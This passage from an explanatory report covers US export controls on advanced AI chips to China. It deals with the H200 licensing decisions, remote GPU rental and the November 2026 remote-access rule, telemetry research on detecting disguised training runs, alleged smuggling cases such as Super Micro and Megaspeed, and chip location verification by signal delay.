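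Three months later the government signalled that it would allow sales again. Officials including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that Chinese companies could already get equal or better chips, according to Shorouk News, an Egyptian outlet. It also reported that John Moolenaar, chair of the House select committee on China, objected in writing that the H20 was far better for inference than anything China could make. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. But Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold few.

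On 8 December 2025 President Trump went much further, announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD the MI325X, in return for 25% of the revenue (JD Supra). The H200 matches the H100's arithmetic speed, which is about 6.7 times the H20's, and has more memory bandwidth than either.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026. BIS would now judge applications for China case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a post by a data-centre services company, gives the H200 a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. It gives the MI325X a TPP of 20,800, 1% below the limit. BIS seems to have set the limits to fit these two existing chips, after Nvidia had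 designed chips to fit the earlier limits in 2022 and 2023.

BIS also made it hard to repeat the A800's success by limiting the policy to chips that were already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared. A company cannot qualify by designing a new chip with a TPP of 20,999. Exporters must explain any change to a chip's specifications since its launch, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment before it leaves the United States. Because the chips must be exported from the United States, those made in Taiwan pass through America for inspection on their way to China, a route that Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes. The government collects its 25% as an import duty when the chips enter the United States.

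Under other conditions, total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and exports may not delay American orders. The Chinese buyer must check its own customers to keep prohibited users from reaching the chips remotely. The applicant must also list remote users with headquarters or parent companies in China or any of seven other countries. BIS can verify the number of chips at the border, but it must rely much more on the buyer's honesty about what happens inside a Chinese data centre.

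In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing records. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that companies had asked to ship 3.4 million H200s and MI325Xs, and that the government approved 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026. Tencent received approval for 150,000, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the car maker BYD for 4,000. Together, these four companies account for 31% of the approved chips. All four are now on a Pentagon list of firms with alleged links to the Chinese military. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that only Tencent was on the list when the Commerce Department approved the sales, and that Alibaba had asked for about 950,000 chips.

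If Chinese companies had received all 879,000 chips, they would have gained the arithmetic performance of roughly as many H100s, or more than 4% of the world stock that Epoch AI estimated in May 2026. They received far fewer. Outlook India cites reports that Nvidia had delivered none by May, and a Commerce official who said in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia then earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October. At $25,000 a chip, roughly the minimum H100 price given by Knoop and Holtmann, that would be about 96,000 chips.

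According to Business Today, Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, later told investors that the company had halted all H200 shipments to China, including those that Washington had approved. Eastland reported in Bloomberg on 4 December 2026 that Nvidia had told investors to expect no revenue from China, and that congressional leaders had agreed to add the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the act, which would ban for at least 18 months the sale to China of chips as capable as Blackwell, the generation after the H200.

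### Whether designing to the limit defeats the rule

Critics can point to the A800 and H800 as proof that chip designers can work out what to build from a published limit. Nvidia responded to the first rule within weeks, but BIS took a year to close the gap. Chinese companies could keep the chips they had bought in the meantime, and DeepSeek-V3 came out more than a year after the gap was closed. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* describes the 2023 revision as an attempt to stop companies from designing products just below the thresholds. Nvidia had the H20 ready within weeks of that revision.

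The opposing view is that a numerical limit is supposed to produce chips just below it. BIS wrote in 2023 that it did not want to interfere unduly with ordinary trade, and it deliberately left slower chips unrestricted. On this view, the rule has worked if Nvidia sells China a chip that is slow enough to be acceptable, even if it is just below the limit.

Which view is right depends on how much useful performance the designer had to give up. The H800 lost none of the H100's AI arithmetic, and good software could hide much of its slower communication. The H20 lost 85%. To match the arithmetic of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, a developer would need about

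2,048 × 15,800 ÷ 2,368 ≈ 13,700

A developer training on H20s would have to pay for almost seven times as much advanced silicon, as well as more servers and electricity. The 2022 test therefore did little to restrict training, while the 2023 test restricted it fairly strongly. Neither did much to restrict inference, where the H20's memory made up for much of its lost processing performance. The weak restriction on inference has become more important as developers have built models that generate long chains of reasoning before they answer.

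The government chose to allow sales of the H200, a faster chip, so a better measure of performance would not have settled the argument over it. Tom's Hardware reports that officials came to see controlled sales as a way to slow China's effort to develop its own chips. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, making a similar argument that shielding Chinese chip makers from American competition strengthens them. Moolenaar disagreed in a letter covered in Reuters' *US lawmaker demands details on Trump’s decision to sell Nvidia H200 chips*. He wrote that Huawei's apparent progress came from a chip it had obtained illegally through shell companies, and that its next chip would be worse because Huawei would have to rely on Chinese factories.

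Huang's argument works only if Chinese companies buy American chips instead of Chinese ones. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese regulators considered requiring companies that import H200s to show that they were also investing in domestic chips. Huawei would then keep its customers, and Chinese AI developers would also gain the H200s. This weakens the case for the sales, although American chips could still take some orders from Huawei.

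Moolenaar also argued that total computing power matters more than the efficiency of each chip. A limit on individual chips cannot control that total, because buyers can order more of the slower ones. The January 2026 rule capped quantities at half of American sales, but that cap rises when Americans buy more. The November 2026 rule applies TPP to whole data centres, with a threshold of 12 million for remote access by Chinese companies, according to National Law Review. About 760 H200s would reach that threshold.

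## Rented and virtual GPUs

The American limits on TPP applied to chips that crossed a border or changed hands, but a company can instead rent a GPU in another country and train a model on it over the internet. The November 2026 rule restricting this depends on data centres knowing who their customers are, whom those customers work for and, in some cases, what they are computing.

### Why renting a chip was not exporting it

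Export controls apply to items, which may be goods, software or technical information. An exporter needs a licence to send a controlled item to certain countries or hand it to certain parties. When a company in Shenzhen rents GPUs in Malaysia, it uploads its code and data and downloads the results, so no controlled chip enters China.

BIS came to the same conclusion in January 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS similarly held that foreigners could remotely use software on an American server as long as they did not receive the code.

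The October 2023 rule came closer to covering rentals. It required a licence to send advanced chips to a third country if they were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, which stopped Chinese companies from buying the chips through a foreign subsidiary. But according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rule did not expressly cover chips that a Malaysian operator owned and only rented to a Chinese company.

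In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences worldwide. The Trump administration announced days before the rule was due to take effect that May that it would not enforce it. Reuters reports that the resulting gap allowed data centres to multiply in countries such as Singapore, where Chinese companies could rent computing power. The rule would also have controlled the weights, or parameters, of some very advanced models. Holland & Knight note that BIS formally removed this control in November 2026. It will therefore not stop Chinese customers from downloading models they have trained abroad.

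Much of this business went to Southeast Asia. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips, according to National Law Review. In Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, large Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of data-centre capacity, according to an S&P Global report cited by The Korea Times. That figure does not count the AI chips they use there or separate AI work from ordinary websites and apps. Some of the imported chips may also have gone on to China illegally, as American investigators suspect happened with the Singapore company Megaspeed. But Chinese companies that could rent the chips lawfully had less reason to smuggle them.

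### What a provider can see

A cloud provider logs chip types and hours for billing, and it also knows the name on the account and how the customer pays. Ansari adds that providers can also record how the chips are connected, how much power they draw and how much network capacity they use. A large training run stands out in these records because it keeps thousands of connected chips busy for weeks. Power use alone is weaker evidence, since climate models and molecular simulations can use a similar amount.

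Some data-centre operators know much less because they only house servers that their tenants own. *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig written before the November 2026 rule, advised such operators to find out who owned and used the GPUs, including any sub-tenants. It also suggested having customers certify that they would not develop advanced AI models. A false certificate gives the operator grounds to end the lease, but the operator still has to discover that it is false. Operators can detect a large cluster from its electricity use, but they cannot tell from this who is using it.

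Virtualisation can hide some of the signals. If several customers share a GPU through vGPU, the provider's software manages the card and can read its counters. With pass-through, the driver runs inside the customer's virtual machine, so the provider cannot ordinarily use the driver to read the counters. A customer that rents a whole server without a hypervisor controls even more of the software.

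Confidential computing would also prevent the provider from checking memory for repeated changes to a model's weights, one of the signs of training that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers. The paper warns against using numerical precision as a sign, because developers now also train models with low-precision numbers, as DeepSeek did. But the provider still knows how many GPUs the customer has and can measure their power use from outside.

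*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) considers the harder case in which an observer can trust neither the GPU nor the computer it is in. It proposes timing calculations and memory accesses, which slow down when the chip is doing other work. This can show that a GPU is busier than its owner admits, but it is weaker evidence of what the GPU is doing.

### Telling training from inference

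Inference needs only a forward pass, whereas training also needs a backward pass, which takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass, and then an update of the weights. According to Ansari, earlier classifiers could identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. That result does not show how well they would work against a customer who disguises the training.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested this with nine readings from Nvidia's software, including power, temperature and memory use. They took each reading once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. In 421 of the runs, they disguised the training, for example by slowing the chip, mixing training with inference or imitating cryptocurrency mining. Over five rounds, they alternated between devising new disguises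 and retraining the detector to recognise them.

The detector correctly classified 98.2% of runs as training or not. To simulate new disguises, Rahman and Tajdari removed each of the 20 families of disguise from the detector's training data in turn and tested the detector on that family. Average accuracy fell to 95.2%, or 92.2% when they included disguises designed by studying the detector. In these tests, the detector recognised training on several GPUs at least 99.6% of the time, but the hardest disguise only about 43% of the time.

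Even the good results would leave a cloud provider with many false alarms. In the main test the detector caught 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. Suppose that a provider has 1,000 customers, of whom 50 are training models. It would correctly flag about 49 of them, along with

950 × 0.0306 ≈ 29

customers who were doing something else. More than a third of the alarms would be false. The provider could check the flagged customers again or set a stricter threshold, but a stricter threshold would also miss more training.

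These readings also have to be genuine. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer controls only its own programs, which is doubtful if the customer also controls the driver. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cables of an H200. They recorded the current ten million times a second, in five-second samples, while the GPU ran 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their detector distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen.

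They then tested four ways of disguising training. The table shows how often the detector still identified it, first with no disguised examples in the detector's own training data and then with examples of the other three disguises. The ranges reflect differences between the language models.

| Disguise | No experience of disguises | Trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Weight update split into pieces | 100% | 100% |
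| GPU slowed down | 74–92% | 100% |
| Training mixed with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Small updates mixed with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| The same, with an extra test for a dip in power | 90–100% | 98–100% |

The hardest disguise to detect used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Its updates are short and easy to miss, but they still cause a brief dip in power, and Gargiulo and Kulp added a separate test for that dip. LoRA is useful for adapting an existing model but is a poor substitute for ordinary training when a developer wants to build a new one.

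Disguise also reduced training speed by 28.1% to 69.3%, so a run that normally took 90 days would take 125 to 293 days. To finish in the original 90 days, a developer would have to rent roughly 1.4 to 3.3 times as many GPUs, which would make the order more conspicuous.

The probe suits a cloud provider, which already has access to the server. But Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one GPU and arranged the training so that every five-second sample contained at least one complete weight update. Luo and colleagues' cluster of gaming cards took about 13 seconds per step, so a five-second sample could have missed the update. A provider could record for longer, but nobody has shown how well the method works across thousands of GPUs with many customers. Even a perfect detector would show only that a customer was training a model, which is usually legal, and not who would receive the model.

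### A customer who needs 10,000 GPUs

Suppose that a Chinese company wants to rent 10,000 H100s abroad, and that the law requires a provider to act only if a single account has access to more than 12 million TPP. This is the number in the November 2026 rule, although that rule does not apply it per account. Each H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so 757 of them fall just under the limit. The company wants

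10,000 × 15,832 ≈ 158 million TPP,

or about 13 times the limit. If it places the whole order through one account, the provider has to act. But 14 accounts could each have about 714 GPUs and stay below the limit. If they were all with one provider, that provider could add them up. With 14 providers, none would know the total. The threshold would fail even if the company gave its real name every time.

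Pooled reporting would correct this. If every provider reported its customers' names, parent companies and TPP to a regulator, the regulator could add up the 14 orders. Providers would have to report customers well below the limit, or the regulator would have no reports to add up. If reporting started at 50 GPUs, the company would need about 200 accounts to avoid being reported at all. A lower threshold would also reveal the business of many more lawful customers to the regulator.

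Adding up orders works only if the regulator knows which ones belong together. Subsidiaries with different names are easy to group if they declare their parent, but not if a nominee holds the shares. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends assuming that apparently separate cloud customers may be working for one actor. The regulator might look for accounts that share a payment source or that start and stop at the same time, though these patterns can have innocent explanations.

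A reseller may be a genuine company that rents 10,000 GPUs and resells access to them, so the provider knows its customer but not who uses the GPUs. Pooled reporting would at least show how large the reseller is and give the regulator a reason to ask who its customers are.

Inference is easy to split, but a company that spread a conventional large training run over 14 sites would lose much of the chips' value. Rahman and Tajdari cite an argument by Seferis and Fist that regulators can detect training runs split among providers, but note that the argument depends on each provider recognising training on its own GPUs.

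### From customer checks to the November 2026 rule

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules have long required banks to establish who their customers are. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed similar duties for companies that rent out very large amounts of computing power. These companies would identify the customer, ask what the order is for and investigate anyone to whom the customer sublet the chips. They would also watch for use that did not match the stated purpose and share information with other providers to catch evasion. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers' identities and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

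BIS took a narrower approach in May 2025, warning that exporters might need a licence if they knew that a foreign cloud provider would use the chips to train models for a Chinese company in support of weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. According to National Law Review, its guidance also told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. Sastry and colleagues' estimate implies that 10 megawatts would power about 8,000 H100s, excluding cooling. The warning did not stop a Chinese company from renting chips to train an ordinary commercial model.

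*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), goes much further by requiring exporters to get a licence if they know that controlled chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or any of 21 other countries. This includes companies whose ultimate parent is based in any of these places. BIS will decide applications case by case.

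The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements.

To enforce the remote-access limit, BIS requires sellers to find out about their customers' customers. A seller must obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether they cover direct and indirect Chinese ownership. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the rule also applies when a data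 centre's customer is from an unrestricted country but trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one.

This makes it harder to hide behind a reseller or a subsidiary, but splitting an order among unconnected providers may still work. The limit applies to a single data centre, or to several "linked" ones that share resources and balance work between them. Fourteen independent data centres with 714 H100s each would apparently stay below it, unless the customer's own use of them made them linked. The rule does not create a shared register that a regulator could use to add up their figures.

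The limit also applies to computing capacity at any one time, however long the customer uses it. On 757 H100s, a run as long as DeepSeek-V3's main one, at 2.664 million GPU-hours, would take

2,664,000 ÷ 757 ÷ 24 ≈ 147 days.

A Chinese company could therefore train a similar model in about five months without exceeding the limit, provided the smaller cluster worked as efficiently.

The rule's wording leaves two other gaps. First, it exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users of shops and social media. Large Chinese technology companies run such systems on GPUs, and a detector that only separates training from inference cannot distinguish training a recommender from training a language model. Second, the rule covers only data centres outside the United States, so its terms do not restrict a Chinese company that rents chips in an American one, as National Law Review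 points out.

In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), John Moolenaar called the rule an important step. Its enforcement may depend on the Commerce Department, which was not eager to write it. BIS noted that the Treasury and the National Security Council had drafted the rule, and dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had recently accused the Commerce Department of holding up stricter controls. President Trump defended Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, saying he had not wanted to damage relations with China.

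Congress could give BIS a firmer legal basis. BIS currently has to treat a change in how a data centre uses its chips as a "transfer", even if the chips stay in the same building with the same operator. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access directly. The House of Representatives passed an earlier version of the bill in September 2024.

Congress may also cover rented chips in the AI Overwatch Act. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports that the White House has added provisions on Chinese access to American chips through overseas data centres. It also cites a report that Nvidia lobbied hard against such restrictions.

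### Objections from providers and host countries

Law firms that advise cloud companies mostly object to the rule's uncertainty. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the rule does not settle whether a data centre must count separate Chinese customers' GPUs together. If it must, 20 unrelated companies with 50 H100s each would push it over the limit, although none of them could train a very large model quickly. Otherwise, a company could get around the limit by posing as several. It is also unclear how to count a vGPU customer's access, because the rule adds up the TPP of whole chips and the customer may have only a quarter of each chip's time.

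Providers also have little time to comply. An operator that already supplies large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies must receive a licence, not just apply for one, by 17 February 2027 to continue. Otherwise, it faces restrictions on future exports. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer add that existing contracts may not entitle operators to the information they now need about their customers' customers.

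The most serious dispute is about past rentals. BIS now maintains that the October 2023 rule already covered some of them, if a Chinese company was the main user of a data centre. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about earlier deployments contestable. Companies built data centres while BIS's opinions of 2009 and 2014 suggested that renting was lawful, and civil penalties can reach twice the value of a transaction, according to Greenberg Traurig. But a company that built a data centre almost entirely for one Chinese customer could hardly have missed the purpose of the 2023 rule. BIS is accepting comments on the interim final rule until 19 January 2027, but the rule already applies, and Nvidia has said it will follow it worldwide.

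BIS also needs some cooperation from the countries where the data centres are. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said his country does not enforce American export controls but does not want companies to use it to get around them, according to The Korea Times. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that Malaysia's trade minister said shortly before the rule appeared that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. These records could help identify large clusters if Malaysia shared them.

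BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. That gives host governments a reason to cooperate, but they would also bear much of the cost. Johor could lose tenants that lease most of its data-centre capacity. Because the exemption in the five named countries favours American companies, a Malaysian cloud company now needs a licence for chips that an American competitor can install next door without one.

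## Smuggled chips and the verification of their location

The American limits on renting depend on exported chips staying in the data centre that the exporter named. Smugglers practise diversion, which means moving a chip to a place or user that its export terms forbid. In the largest American case, prosecutors allege that a group sent servers to China and left replicas in a warehouse for inspectors to find. Nvidia has since decided to require electronic location checks at some foreign sites, and Congress may soon require some form of verification for all advanced chips sent abroad.

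### What courts have established and what prosecutors allege

On 8 December 2025, the day President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China, the Justice Department made public a smuggling investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) reports that Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty to smuggling H100s and H200s worth at least $160 million. Two other businessmen, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, had been charged but not convicted. Prosecutors allege that the network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand and declared the GPUs as generic computer parts. They also accuse Yuan of helping to organise sham inspections.

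A larger case involves Super Micro, a Californian maker of AI servers. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, they had a Southeast Asian company order servers as if for its own use. That company then allegedly used a logistics firm to repack the servers in unmarked boxes and send them to China.

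Press reports value this case at either $2.5 billion or $510 million. The first figure is everything the Southeast Asian company bought from the manufacturer in 2024 and 2025, while the second is the minimum value of the American-assembled servers that the group allegedly diverted between late April and mid-May 2025. Some reports, such as Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*, treat the whole $2.5 billion as diverted. The Justice Department accuses the three men of conspiring to divert "billions of dollars' worth" of servers, but $510 million is the only amount it specifies as having gone to China.

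In October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiring to violate export controls and to defraud the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea does not establish the guilt of the other two. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's (2026) *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, and Chang is a fugitive, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro, which has cut ties with all three.

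Several other cases have led to charges. A federal grand jury indicted Greg Lui, who allegedly sent more than $300 million worth of servers to China through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, according to CBS News' *LA County man accused of smuggling $300 million of computer servers*. GZERO Media reports that Taiwanese authorities charged several people in August 2026 over 74 servers worth about $40 million, and it counts roughly six smuggling cases in the United States. In one of those, three people allegedly tried to buy chips in California and ship them through Thailand, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*.

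### Megaspeed

The Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, but no prosecutor has charged the company. In November 2026 BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods and technology. BIS will refuse these companies a licence by default. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the stated reason, a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion. BIS did not claim that any diversion had occurred.

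Megaspeed bought about $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware and rented much of it to the Chinese company Alibaba, according to NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal*. BIS had long treated remote rental as outside the export rules, so this does not show smuggling. GZERO Media reports a more serious allegation, that some of Megaspeed's servers ended up at a technology company in Shanghai. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Alibaba says that one of the other blacklisted companies, which it owns, was listed in error.

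The government acted slowly. Raj's *Explained* dates the start of the investigation to 2024. In May 2025 Commerce officials asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and a month later Nvidia stopped selling to the company. BIS took another 17 months to list Megaspeed.

How much the listing adds is also disputed. Chris McGuire, a former official who worked on export controls, argued that it would hardly affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips, because most of them are made in Taiwan and BIS had left out a designation that extends a listing to more foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replied that a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. If so, the gap affects only slower chips. Malaysia's response may matter more for the hardware Megaspeed already has, because the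 government plans to tell data centres there not to host or serve any of the seven companies.

### How many chips have reached China

The criminal cases give a partial count of smuggled GPUs. Operation Gatekeeper and the Super Micro, Lui and Taiwanese cases involved about $1 billion in total, most of it only alleged. The 74 servers in the Taiwanese case were worth about $540,000 each, or about $68,000 per GPU if each server held the usual eight. $1 billion would buy roughly 15,000 GPUs at that price, or 40,000 at $25,000 each, the minimum H100 price that Knoop and Holtmann gave.

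Estimates of the total are higher and much less certain. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because CNAS had to infer the number from indirect evidence.

Newer evidence suggests that the total is unlikely to be near the bottom of that range. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* reports, citing Bloomberg, that American officials believe China has obtained at least 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips. The same number was given earlier as the capacity of dozens of data centres under construction in western China. That capacity does not prove that the chips were delivered, and the officials have not explained how they concluded that smugglers had supplied that many. Their figure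 is also cumulative, whereas CNAS estimated a single year, so if the CNAS median is right, the cumulative total should by now be well above 115,000.

According to GZERO Media, public records show that Chinese universities and research institutes were still acquiring restricted Nvidia chips in November 2026. Chinese law does not forbid such purchases, so the buyers had no reason to hide them. The purchases are evidence against Nvidia's claim that Chinese buyers have no need for smuggled chips because Huawei's have improved so much. The size of the trade cannot be determined from these records, which cover only one kind of buyer.

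### Why documents and inspections failed

Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify how and where they will use them, and to accept in-person inspections. In the Super Micro case, the certificates were allegedly false, and the inspections relied on labels that anyone could move.

Super Micro's own auditors visited the Southeast Asian company's warehouse in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the group had filled it with some of its thousands of non-working replicas, and that the real servers were already in China. Before a later inspection by the Commerce Department, Sun and another broker allegedly moved labels and serial-number stickers to the replicas and their boxes. A serial number no longer links a server to its export record once the sticker has been moved to another machine. In Operation Gatekeeper, by contrast, the chips were allegedly real but carried a false brand.

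Inspectors could have exposed the replicas by switching on a random sample of the servers and running a calculation on each. They apparently did not, perhaps partly because of who was inspecting. GZERO Media reports that Nvidia and Super Micro often left these checks to local sales staff, who have an incentive to sell, and that prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers. The audit also came late, since the $510 million worth of servers had allegedly left for China by mid-May, three months earlier.

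The buyer's electricity capacity would have been a better clue than stickers. Engadget names the Southeast Asian buyer as OBON, a company in Bangkok. American officials argue that Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the roughly 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity needed to run so many servers. All of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts for AI. An Nvidia spokesperson answered that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country is an opportunity, not a warning sign, and that start-ups can use servers as security for loans to build data centres. That could explain why a new company might order servers early, but a seller could still ask where $2.5 billion worth of them would run and check whether the building existed.

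### Measuring distance by signal delay

A location check uses a secret key inside the chip and a measurement of time instead of a sticker and an inspector's visit. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, called a challenge. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back. The server checks the signature to establish which chip replied, and measures how long the exchange took. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

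No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. If the round trip takes time t and the signal travels at speed v, then

distance ≤ v × t ÷ 2.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km a second. A round trip of 10 milliseconds (ms) therefore means that the chip is at most

200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

away. Detours in the cable, busy routers and the time the chip needs to sign all lengthen the exchange, and so does any delay that a smuggler adds on purpose. Each of these can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but none can make it seem nearer.

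A GPU usually reaches the internet through the computer it is installed in, which its owner controls. In 2021, the owner of a GeForce card could use that control to give Nvidia's driver a false model number. Such control helps much less against location verification. The owner's computer can delay or withhold the challenge, but it cannot sign a response without the key, and forwarding the challenge to a chip in another country takes time.

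To be cautious, the formula needs to use the speed of radio signals in air, which is almost 300,000 km a second, about 50% faster than light in fibre. If it used the speed of light in fibre, a smuggler with a chain of radio links could keep a chip farther away than the calculated limit. At the speed of radio, a 10 ms reply means the chip could be up to 1,500 km away.

For export controls, the measurement mainly has to show that a chip is outside China. Suppose a buyer declares that its chips are in Bangkok, roughly 800 km from the nearest Chinese territory. If a server in Bangkok receives the signed reply within 5 ms of sending its request, the chip is at most 750 km away, even if the signal travels at the speed of light, so it cannot be in China.

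The method is of little use with too few servers. If the nearest one were in Singapore, about 1,400 km from Bangkok, a round trip over a perfect fibre connection would take 14 ms. With ordinary detours the reply might take 25 ms, which would show only that the chip is within 2,500 km of the server. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so the test could not distinguish a chip that was really in Bangkok from one smuggled to Hainan. Regulators would need servers close to the main data centres, run by trustworthy operators, since a dishonest operator could report a false time.

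Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which takes the estimate from another outlet. At the speed of signals in fibre, that distance corresponds to a round-trip timing error of only 0.3 ms. This accuracy is more than enough to tell Thailand from China in most places, but not to distinguish two data centres in the same city. Location verification also cannot show who is using a chip, so it does not address remote rental.

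Location verification depends on the key staying in the chip. A smuggler who extracted the key could install a copy on an ordinary computer in Bangkok, which would respond promptly while the GPU ran in China. How hard the key is to extract depends on the chip's physical protection.

The simplest way for a smuggler to evade a location check is to disconnect the chip. Lawfully owned chips also go silent, because they break, sit in warehouses or run on networks with no internet connection. The regulator therefore needs a rule for chips that do not reply. Suppose it checks 100,000 chips every month and 1% are silent for innocent reasons. It would have 1,000 cases to look into each month, far too many to visit. But innocent cases should be scattered among many owners, whereas a smuggled shipment would leave thousands of one buyer's chips silent at the same time.

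A rule requiring every server to reply from its declared site within 30 days of delivery might have exposed the alleged Super Micro scheme sooner. The servers that allegedly went to China by mid-May 2025 would have been overdue by mid-June, two months before the first audit that prosecutors describe. But the chips would already have been in China, and a location check can't stop their use there unless the maker can also disable them remotely.

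### Nvidia's tracking software

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a free tool that lets customers monitor their GPUs across several data centres, and it became generally available in May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes an open-source program that runs on each server, reads GPU data without changing anything, and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system also uses communication delays to assess whether chips are at their authorised sites.

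The tool was optional for customers at first. On 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive was due to testify to the Senate Banking Committee, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for neoclouds outside the United States. Neoclouds, which are companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, will be able to use it to prove the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking* adds that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

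Nvidia has not announced when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what will happen to a company that refuses. It says more than 100,000 GPUs already use the tool, but nobody outside the company has checked this figure. Even if each were three times as fast as an H100, they would make up only about 1.5% of the world's AI computing power, by Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate.

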